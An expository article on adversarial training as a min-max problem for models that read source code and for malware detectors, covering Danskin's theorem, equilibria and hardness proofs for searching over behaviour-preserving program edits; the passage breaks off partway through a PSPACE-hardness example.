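# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and why its inner maximisation is hard for program edits

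## Classifiers, adversarial examples and edits to programs

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. A search changes each training example in the permitted way that most increases the model's error, and the model then learns from the changed example. This is a min-max problem because training minimises an error that the search has maximised. Much of the early work dealt with image recognition, where the permitted changes are slight shifts in pixel values and calculus can show which shifts increase the error. Researchers have since applied the method to models that take computer programs as input, such as tools that describe source code and detectors of malicious software. For these models, the permitted changes are rewrites that leave the program working as before, and the one that most increases the error is much harder to find.

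### Loss and ordinary training

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a program, and assigns it one label from a finite list. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and output the most probable one. The function's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses the example of a detector with many sensors. The sensor readings form the input x, the label y is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton, and a simulator supplies examples with known labels.

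The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At a probability of 98% the loss is about 0.02, at 50% it is about 0.7, and at 1% it is about 4.6. The zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, is simpler but a poor guide for training, because a slight change in the parameters usually has no effect on it.

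The risk of a model is its expected loss over all the inputs it might meet, each counted as often as it occurs:

R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs, so training works with the average loss over the labelled examples at hand, the empirical risk. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, which gives the direction in which the empirical risk rises fastest, and each step moves the parameters the opposite way:

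new θ = old θ − η × (gradient of the empirical risk at the old θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, give 0.001 as an example. The steps continue until the loss stops falling, possibly at a local minimum rather than the global one. Developers then test the model on separate examples, since a model can fit its training data and still do badly on new examples.

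A model can have a very low risk and a good test score and still be wrong on a great many inputs that almost never occur. Risk is an average, so these inputs contribute almost nothing to it.

### An image and a Java method

An adversary can look for such inputs with the same kind of gradient calculation that trains the model. It keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a fixed example.

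Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They shifted every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the slope of the loss at that pixel. This corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. According to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, the network labelled the original picture a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference.

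Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to many tiny shifts adding up. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε × m × n. With 100,000 pixel values and ε at 0.007, the sum moves by 700m. Random noise of the same size moves it far less, because the shifts mostly cancel.

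The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input changed in an allowed way so that the model gets it wrong. The allowed set is the set of all changed versions the adversary may choose from. Here it contains every image in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most ε.

Programs have adversarial examples too. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, show one for code2seq, a model that reads the body of a method (a named block of code) and predicts its name. (The paper was published at the software-engineering conference SANER in 2022 as Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues.) Their Java method goes through a list and returns the position of the element that equals a given target, or −1 if there is none. The model correctly predicts the name `indexOfTarget`. The researchers then insert two logging statements, which print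 "Begin search" at the start and "Found" when the method finds the element. The method still returns the same values, but the model now predicts `search`.

The failure is mild, because `search` is not an absurd name for that method and the word appears in the inserted text. Yefet and colleagues report a starker case with a related model, code2vec, which gave a sorting method the name `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with a still higher probability. When they instead kept the original names and declared an unused variable called `upperhexdigits`, it predicted `escape` with a probability of 100%. They had chosen both wrong names in advance and searched for changes that would produce them.

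A wrong method name inconveniences a programmer, but the same weakness in a malware detector would let an attacker get a malicious program classified as safe by making a trivial change to it.

### The forms in which a model receives a program

A neural network computes with numbers, so the program has to be turned into numbers first. The simplest way starts by cutting the text into tokens (keywords, names, operators and brackets). Many models split names further, so that `indexOfTarget` becomes "index", "of" and "target". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of real numbers that represents the token.

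A syntax tree makes explicit the structure that a sequence of tokens leaves implicit. Its inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and conditions, and its leaves for variable names and constants. The condition `x > 0` becomes a "greater than" node with two leaves, `x` and `0`. Some models take paths through the tree as input instead of the tree itself. In code2seq, each path goes from one leaf up to the lowest node above both ends, then down to another leaf. The model's input includes only a random sample of these paths.

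Malware detectors often use a cruder representation, a binary feature vector. This is a long list of 1s and 0s, each showing whether the program has a certain property, such as requesting permission to read the contacts or calling a particular system function. The vector does not record the order or structure of the code.

One change to a program can therefore affect the inputs of different models quite differently. Renaming a variable that occurs five times changes five tokens and every path that ends at one of those five leaves, but it does not change a feature vector that lists only permissions and system calls.

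### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real objects (here, programs), from the feature space, which contains the vectors that the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ converts each program z to its vector φ(z).

The distinction hardly matters for images, because an image is already a grid of numbers, and changing the numbers changes the image. A program, however, generally cannot be recovered from its vector. Two different programs can share a vector, and some vectors correspond to no program. The mapping from programs to vectors usually has no derivative either. So a gradient may show which entries of the vector to change, but not which lines of code would change them.

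Suppose a detector is less likely to flag apps that use the camera. Changing the camera entry in the feature vector from 0 to 1 is easy. Making the same change in a working app requires inserting code that uses the camera, and that code may bring a permission request and further function calls, each with its own entry. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features. Changing an entry from 1 to 0 is often harder, since the malware may need the function that exposes it. For this reason, some software features may only be added. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) gives much the same reasons why attacks on malware detectors are harder to carry out than attacks in other fields.

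For models of source code, the gap mostly slows training. Tools that rewrite programs usually work on the syntax tree. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, every change tried during training requires going back to the tree, rewriting it and recomputing the model's input.

### Why preserved behaviour replaces visual similarity

A pixel's brightness can change very slightly, but tokens are discrete, and there is nothing between `<` and `<=`. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether the program still does the same thing. Replacing `<` with `<=` adds one character and can make a loop run once too often, while renaming every variable changes text throughout the program without affecting the computation.

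Work on images limits the size of a perturbation so that the correct label stays the same. A panda whose pixels have changed by 0.007 is still a panda. Edits to programs have to preserve behaviour for the same reason. If the new version does what the old one did, the old label should still hold. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) draws the same parallel between adversarial attacks and behaviour-preserving changes to code.

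The substitute is imperfect because people can see the odd name `ttypes` in the code but can't see the noise on the panda. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore ask that, besides preserving behaviour, the new program should look plausible to a human analyst and the change should survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. Names are a further difficulty because they carry meaning for people even though they don't affect what the program does. If someone renames `total` to `password`, the program runs as before, but a model that describes code for human readers could reasonably change its description.

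Ramakrishnan and colleagues take "the same behaviour" to mean that the old and new programs return the same output for every input. The logging statements meet this definition only if printed text does not count as output. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues run a set of tests instead, which may not trigger every difference. The alternative is to allow only changes from a fixed list, each designed to preserve behaviour.

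### Edits and edit sequences

An edit is a program transformation from such a list. Take this method, which adds up an array:

```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) {
        total += a[i];
    }
    return total;
}
```

Three edits turn it into the version below. One renames the variable `total`, one turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop, and one adds a statement that never runs:

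```java
int sum(int[] a) {
    if (false) { int unused = 0; }
    int result = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < a.length) {
        result += a[i];
        i++;
    }
    return result;
}
```

Most edits leave something to choose, and these choices are the edit's parameters (a different thing from the parameters of the model). A renaming needs a variable and a new name. A dead statement needs a position and some content. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use eight edits. In their software chance decides which variable or position an edit affects, and the edit leaves at most one kind of choice open, as a hole in the program:

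| Edit | What fills the hole |
|---|---|
| Add a statement that never runs | Name of its unused variable |
| Rename a local variable | New name |
| Rename a parameter of the method | New name |
| Rename a field (a variable that belongs to an object) | New name |
| Replace `true` or `false` by an equivalent expression | Text inside the expression |
| Unroll a `while` loop by one step | No hole |
| Wrap the method in a statement that catches errors and passes them on | Name of the variable that holds the error |
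| Add a print statement | Text to print |

A program sketch is a program with holes. For example, `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }` is a sketch that becomes valid code once a name replaces the blank.

Yefet and colleagues restrict themselves to renaming variables and adding dead code because both are safe without any analysis of what the program does. Reordering two statements is safe only if neither depends on the other. The loop conversion above can also go wrong if the body of the `for` loop contains `continue`, which jumps to the next round. The `for` loop still increments the counter, but in a careless `while` version the jump skips `i++`, and the loop may never end.

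An edit sequence applies several edits one after another. Applying T₁ and then T₂ turns the program x into T₂(T₁(x)). The order can matter. Suppose one edit converts the `for` loop of `sum` into a `while` loop, and another unrolls `while` loops by one step. If the conversion comes first, the result contains an extra copy of the loop body. If the unrolling comes first, there is no `while` loop to unroll, so only the conversion has any effect. An adversary who may use several edits therefore has to choose the edits, their order, and what goes into every hole.

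### NP-hard and PSPACE-hard

The terms NP-hard and NP-complete, from complexity theory, describe how hard such a search can be. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

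PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP, since a computer can try the candidate solutions one by one and reuse the same memory. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. In sliding-block puzzles, a typical example, the shortest solution can have so many moves that writing it down would take too long.

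Both terms describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-hard or PSPACE-hard even though many instances that come up in practice are easy.

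## What is proved about the min-max problem

Adversarial training lowers the adversarial risk, the average loss when the worst member of its allowed set replaces each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem in a form that many later papers adopted:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

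In the formula, δ is a list of changes to the pixel values of an image x, and S contains every δ that the adversary may add. The inner maximisation keeps the parameters θ fixed and finds the highest loss that any δ in S can cause. It does this separately for each image, so each image has its own δ. E averages the resulting losses over images and their labels, and the outer minimisation chooses the θ that makes this average lowest.

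The formula specifies a set of allowed changes, S, rather than a particular attack. A low worst loss on an input therefore rules out every attack that stays within S, whereas a defence built against one known attack may fail against the next. With the cross-entropy loss, a worst loss below 0.69 means that the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so none can cause an error. The formula also let Mądry and colleagues treat existing attacks as approximate methods for the inner maximisation. Examples are the single step that changed the panda's label to gibbon and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed set after each.

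Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work for every allowed value of uncertain data.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted the formula to programs:

min over θ of E[ max over q in Qᵏ of L(θ, q(x), y) ]

Here q is a sequence of k edits together with whatever fills their holes, q(x) is the resulting program, and Qᵏ is the set of all such sequences. A k-adversary may choose any sequence in Qᵏ. The outer problem is unchanged, but the inner one is now a search over discrete sequences, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues show is PSPACE-hard.

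### One parameter and two edits

A small example illustrates most of what theorists have proved about this problem. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the training set contains one program, and the adversary must apply one of two edits to that program. The loss is (θ − 1)² after the first edit and (θ + 1)² after the second.

| θ | Loss after first edit | Loss after second edit | Worst loss |
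|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The worst loss is (|θ| + 1)². Its graph has a sharp corner at θ = 0, where it reaches its minimum of 1, the min-max value. Changing θ can bring either loss down to 0, but the other then rises to 4.

### Danskin's theorem

Gradient descent on the worst loss needs the slope of a maximum, and the edit that attains the maximum may differ as θ varies. John Danskin solved this problem in the 1960s, in work on the allocation of weapons. His theorem requires the set of allowed changes to be compact, which for vectors of real numbers means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The loss must also be differentiable in θ for every allowed change, and this gradient must vary continuously with both θ and the change.

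Under these conditions, if exactly one allowed change maximises the loss at the current θ, the worst loss has a gradient there, equal to the gradient of the ordinary loss with that change held fixed. Training can therefore find the worst change, apply it to the input and take an ordinary gradient step on the result.

At θ = 0.5 the second edit is the worst, and the slope of its loss is 2(θ + 1) = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.2 and the worst loss falls from 2.25 to 1.44. The step lowers the worst loss because the second edit remains the worst for every positive θ, so the worst loss equals the loss after that edit throughout this region. For images, the worst δ usually shifts a little when θ changes, but to first order this shift doesn't affect the maximum.

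Programs meet the compactness condition because a fixed k, a finite list of edits and a finite vocabulary for the holes allow only finitely many edit sequences, and every finite set is compact. With unlimited time, one could compute every loss and pick the highest. The loss is also automatically continuous in the change, because no two distinct edit sequences are arbitrarily close together. None of the conditions requires a derivative with respect to the change. Once the worst edited program is known, the gradient in θ is as easy to compute as for any other program. Discreteness removes only the gradient with respect to the input, which image attacks use to find the maximiser.

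Compactness can fail in settings that look smoother. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the adversary chooses a probability distribution over perturbations. The set of such distributions may not be compact, so the paper adds assumptions to prove a similar result.

The smoothness condition is more troublesome, for both images and programs. Many networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and so give the loss corners. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a corner. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version of the theorem that allows some corners, but not peaks like that of −|θ| at 0, which networks can have.

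### When several edits are equally bad

At θ = 0 both edits cause a loss of 1, and the worst loss has no gradient. Danskin's theorem still gives the worst loss's rate of change in any direction as the largest of the tied edits' rates in that direction. Moving θ to the right lowers the first edit's loss at a rate of 2 and raises the second's at the same rate, so the worst loss rises at a rate of 2. Moving θ to the left swaps the roles of the edits, and the worst loss again rises at a rate of 2.

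Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst loss if the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. In the two-edit example, the gradient for the first edit at θ = 0 is −2. A step against it with learning rate η takes θ to 2η and raises the worst loss from 1 to (1 + 2η)², however small η is.

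Mądry and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss rises when the parameters move along the gradient, and they wrongly infer that it falls when the parameters move the opposite way. That inference is valid for a differentiable function, but at a corner the loss can rise in both directions.

In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, illustrates the point with the loss θδ, where δ can be any number from −1 to 1. The worst loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but moving θ in either direction increases the worst loss.

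In both examples, θ = 0 is already the best value, so no step could have helped. A step can help if we add a second parameter u and include u² in both losses. At θ = 0 and u = 0.5, each edit causes a loss of 1.25, and reducing u would lower both losses. But the gradient for the first edit is (−2, 1), so a step against it with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to θ = 0.2 and u = 0.4, where the worst loss is 1.60. With the same learning rate, a step against the average of the two edits' gradients, (0, 1), leaves θ at 0, reduces u to 0.4 and lowers the worst loss to 1.16.

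Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), collects several of the worst changes and computes the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the same calculation for text classifiers, using a finite collection of adversarial examples in place of the full set of maximisers.

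If the losses are convex in the parameters, meaning that their graphs never rise above a straight line between any two of their points, the uncorrected method still works in the long run. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this version of the theorem. The gradient at any maximiser is then a subgradient of the worst loss, which means it is the slope of a line or plane that touches the graph of the worst loss and never rises above it. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) describes the full set of subgradients as all weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but if it is short enough it brings the parameters closer to the minimum. The bad step above raised the worst loss from 1.25 to 1.60 but reduced the distance to the best point, θ = u = 0, from 0.50 to 0.45. This guarantee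 does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex in the parameters.

It is less clear how often ties matter in practice. Cevher reports that searches from different starting points find perturbations of the same image that are far apart but cause similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this pattern with 100,000 starting points per image. Similar losses are not exact ties, and where one change is strictly the worst, a short enough step does lower the worst loss. But the step may have to be very short. At θ = 0.05 in the one-parameter example, the second edit's loss is higher by only 0.2. A step with learning rate 0.1 takes θ to −0.16, and the worst loss rises from 1.10 to 1.35.

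Two edit sequences can have exactly the same loss, for instance when they apply the same two renamings in different orders and produce the same program. Such ties are harmless because the same program has the same gradient.

The corollary is wrong, but correcting it with DDi has not yet given better results than PGD training on the networks people commonly use. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. DDi raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, in networks with smooth units and without batch normalisation (a common rescaling of a network's internal values). PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the paper's theory cannot explain why.

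### When the search misses the worst edit

Danskin's theorem requires a true maximiser, and practical searches are rarely proved to find one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that, for this reason, the theorem does not strictly apply, and instead cites the good empirical results of adversarial training.

Mądry and colleagues offer a partial defence. If the search finds a change that is the worst only within some smaller set S′, the theorem applies to an adversary confined to S′, and the step makes progress against that adversary.

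This is correct, but it can be of very little use. If the search always returns the first edit, S′ contains only that edit, and every training step lowers (θ − 1)², as the theorem guarantees. Training ends at θ = 1, where the search finds a loss of 0 but the true worst loss is 4. If training began at θ = 0, it has quadrupled the true worst loss, and the losses recorded during training don't show the increase.

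A search can also harm training when it finds an edit whose loss is close to the worst possible. At θ = 0.05, the first edit causes a loss of 0.90 and the second causes a loss of 1.10. A search that returns the first edit achieves 82% of the worst possible loss, but the gradient from that edit has the wrong sign.

Gradient searches can also stall. Liang and colleagues give the example of the loss max(θx′, 0)², where the adversary may choose any x′ from −1 to 1. At θ = 1, the loss is highest at x′ = 1, where it equals 1. But the gradient with respect to x′ is zero at x′ = 0, so a search that starts there does not move. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero at that point, so training stops even though a better θ exists.

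For images, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reaches similar losses from many starting points, and they take this as evidence that it usually gets close to the maximum. They acknowledge that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods don't find. Their evidence comes from gradient searches over pixel values, so it doesn't automatically apply to edit sequences.

### Who moves first

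In the min-max problem, the adversary chooses an edit after seeing the model's parameters. In the max-min problem, the order is reversed: the adversary commits to an edit and the model then adapts. In the two-edit example, the model can respond to the first edit with θ = 1 and to the second with θ = −1. Its loss is 0 either way, so the max-min value is 0, while the min-max value is 1. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value, because seeing the opponent's choice first is never a disadvantage. The difference between the two values is called the duality gap. The adversary moves first whenever someone edits the training programs once and then trains a model on the result.

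A saddle point is a pair of choices, one by each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium. It can exist only if the duality gap is zero, so the two-edit example has no saddle point when the adversary must choose a single edit. If the adversary picks the first edit, the model moves to θ = 1, the adversary switches to the second edit, the model moves to θ = −1, and the cycle repeats. A min-max problem can have a solution without having a saddle point, as this one does at θ = 0, although Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem.

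Randomisation closes the gap. Suppose that the adversary uses the first edit with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, and that the model knows p but not the outcome. The expected loss is

p(θ − 1)² + (1 − p)(θ + 1)²

The model's best reply is θ = 2p − 1, which leaves an expected loss of 4p(1 − p). The adversary maximises this loss by choosing p = ½, which gives a loss of 1, equal to the min-max value. The even mixture and θ = 0 form a saddle point. An even mixture also made the θ parts of the two gradients cancel.

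Only the adversary had to randomise here, because both losses are convex in θ. Without convexity, the model may have to randomise as well. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a number line. Half of the inputs lie at 0 and are labelled −1. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labelled +1. The adversary may move each input by at most 1. Only two classifiers are allowed. One predicts +1 only to the left of −½, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of ½.

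Each rule alone misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered inputs and all inputs under attack. The adversary can move inputs at 0 to whichever side the rule labels +1, and inputs at −1 and 1 to 0, where both rules predict −1. If the classifier instead picks one of the two rules with equal probability for each prediction, the error rate under attack falls from 1 to ¾, because only one of the rules misclassifies an input moved away from 0, so that attack works half the time. If the adversary always moved the inputs at 0 to the right, the classifier could switch to the rule that predicts +1 only on the left and cut its error rate to ½. The adversary must therefore also choose the side at random, with equal probability. Once both do this, neither can gain by changing strategy.

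Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had already proved a broader negative result for classifiers with two labels. They show that no equilibrium exists without randomisation if the adversary incurs a small penalty for each input it changes or for the distance it moves them. The adversary's best attack changes only inputs close enough to the boundary between the labels for the change to succeed. The classifier's best reply is to relabel the strip these inputs have left, which makes a different attack best. They also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does better against such an adversary. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training, though a stronger attack might lower either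 number.

Meunier and colleagues then proved that the duality gap is zero when both the model and the adversary may randomise, provided that the loss is non-negative and bounded and meets a mild continuity condition. The zero-one loss meets these conditions for ordinary networks, but the cross-entropy loss is unbounded and would have to be capped. An optimal mixture always exists for the adversary, but the model may have only mixtures whose loss is arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

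The most useful part of their analysis for adversarial training may be the smaller result that, once the model is fixed, even if it is randomised, some single change to each input is at least as damaging as any mixture of changes. The inner maximisation can therefore still search for one edit sequence. The adversary needs to randomise only when it has to choose its strategy before the model is fixed.

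Finding the equilibrium is a separate problem from proving that it exists. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) restricts both sides to finite lists of known attacks and defences. The game then becomes a table of payoffs, and linear programming finds the best mixtures in time polynomial in the size of the table. A table with a column for every edit sequence would grow exponentially with k.

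### Highest loss and wrong answers

These results take the loss as given, but a user of the model cares about errors, which the zero-one loss counts. Training lowers a smooth substitute, called a surrogate, which is usually the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so minimising it lowers an upper bound on the number of errors.

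Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object that this reasoning fails for the adversary. Raising a ceiling does not raise what is underneath it. A version of their example with ten labels makes this concrete. Suppose the adversary can choose between two changes to an input:

| Change | Probability of correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
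|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

Even with a perfect search, an adversary who maximises the cross-entropy picks A and misses the only change that causes an error.

As a remedy, Robey and colleagues give the two sides different objectives. The adversary maximises the margin, which is the model's score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one. It searches separately for each wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin. That change causes an error if its margin is positive; otherwise, no allowed change does. The model then trains on the chosen input with the usual cross-entropy loss. The game is called "non-zero-sum" because one side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss. The equivalence between a positive margin and an error holds for any set of allowed changes, including a finite set of edit sequences,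 but the method relies on gradients to find the largest margin.

The usual objective gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case error rate, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the usual formulation loses all guarantees of robustness. If the true worst cross-entropy on an input is below 0.69, no allowed change causes an error, whichever objective the adversary had. Robey and colleagues' own objective gives a tighter bound, based in the example on a loss of 0.71 instead of 2.21. Researchers still disagree about whether minimising the adversarial surrogate must also minimise the worst-case error rate. Robey and colleagues cite two papers that claim no convex surrogate achieves this for linear models, and a third that disputes the claim.

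Their experiments suggest that the mismatch does little harm on CIFAR-10 if training stops at the right moment. At its best point in training, a PGD-trained network classified 46.7% of the test images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, and a network trained with their method classified 45.7% correctly. By the end of training, the PGD-trained network had dropped to 39.9%, while the other was still at 45.4%. On nine published robust models, their attack always gave slightly higher accuracies than AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that needs far more computation, but the difference was never more than 0.2 percentage points. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), restates the argument without weakening it.

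How much the objection matters for programs depends on the number of labels. A malware detector usually has two, in which case the cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does, and a perfect search finds the same edit sequence whichever of them it maximises. An imperfect search may still benefit from a different loss, because the cross-entropy is almost flat where the model is confidently right, which is where an attack has to start. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) has the adversary maximise a reflected version of the surrogate loss, which lies below the zero-one loss instead of above it, and proves that the PGD search then converges for two-layer networks. A model that predicts method names, by contrast, has an enormous number of possible wrong answers, and a separate search for each would take far too much computation.

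## Proofs that the search over edit sequences is hard

### Pixels within a box

The inner maximisation is hard in the worst case even for images, where gradients can guide the search. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The search for an adversarial example is a case of this problem, as the same team notes in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The input conditions keep each pixel value within ε of the original, and the output condition requires some wrong label to score at least as high as the correct one.

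The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃:

clause value = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The network gives each clause a value of 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. A term like "not c" enters as 1 − c. The network then adds up the clause values, so for a formula with 20 clauses the sum reaches 20 only if every clause is true.

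Pixel values can also lie between 0 and 1, and this nearly ruins the argument. If every variable is ½, the terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gets the value 1 and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added a check to keep such values out. For each variable x and a small number τ, the network computes

max(0, τ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + τ)

and the result must lie between 0 and τ. But at x = ½ the result is 0, which passes. Demanding a result of exactly τ would work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this step fails and repaired it.

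Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which places the problem in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not rule out that every suitable input has too many digits to write down quickly. The repair is to guess, for each ReLU, whether it passes its input on or outputs 0. Once these guesses are fixed, the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the right on-off pattern among the 2ʳ that r ReLUs allow. The problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

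*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) restates the result for the inner maximisation. Finding the highest loss over a box of perturbations is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Some networks are still tractable. Katz and colleagues' algorithm handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and proved for certain inputs that no small change alters the network's advice. The ReLUs in such a network have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, but the algorithm could ignore many of the ReLUs.

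### Words from a list

Discrete choices make the search hard for a reason unrelated to ReLUs. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers an adversary who may replace a limited number of words in a document, each with a word from its own short list, to raise the score of a chosen wrong label. The paper shows that this search is NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given set add up to a given target.

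Suppose a document has four words with embeddings 3, 7, 12 and 20, and each word can be replaced only by one with embedding 0. The model adds up the embeddings, and the score rises as the sum gets closer to 22. The best attack replaces only the fourth word, because 3 + 7 + 12 = 22. A method that always found the best replacements quickly would also solve subset sum quickly. If the embeddings could vary continuously, the score would be easy to maximise, because moving uphill would lead to its single peak.

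The printed proof mistakenly maximises the squared distance from the target instead of minimising it. The problem is still hard after the correction, but the corrected score is concave, so the proof does not establish the claim by Lei and colleagues that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers. The proof also needs numbers whose length grows with the document, because subset sum is easy when the numbers are short. Real embeddings store each number in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, though they have hundreds of coordinates and the proof uses only one.

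The search is hard because the words interact, so whether replacing the 20 helps depends on what happens to the other three. If the score were a weighted sum of the embeddings, the adversary could quickly work out the best gain for each word separately and take the largest ones. Lei and colleagues also give conditions under which a greedy search provably comes close to the best attack.

### Automata inside a program

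Unlike word substitutions, edits to a program may have an order, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues' proof of PSPACE-hardness uses this. The proof relies on finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. An automaton starts in one state, moves to another according to a fixed table each time it reads a letter, and accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as accepting.

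Telling whether one automaton accepts any string is easy, but in 1977 Dexter Kozen proved that telling whether several automata accept a string in common is PSPACE-complete. The shortest such string can be very long. For example, three automata that count the letter "a" in cycles of 2, 3 and 5, starting at 0 and accepting at 1, 2 and 4 respectively, have ten states in total, and the shortest string they all accept has 29 letters. Adding three more automata for cycles of 7, 11 and 13, each accepting at its highest count, brings the total to 41 states and the shortest common string to 30,029 letters.

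Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn the automata into a program with one variable per automaton, which holds that automaton's current state:

```java
int v1 = 0;
int v2 = 0;
int v3 = 0;
```

They then define an edit with one hole, for a letter. Applying it rewrites all the assignments at once, so that each variable holds the state its automaton moves to after reading that letter. The loss is 1 if every variable holds an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For the three counting automata, the edits have this effect:

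| Edits applied | v1 | v2 | v3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

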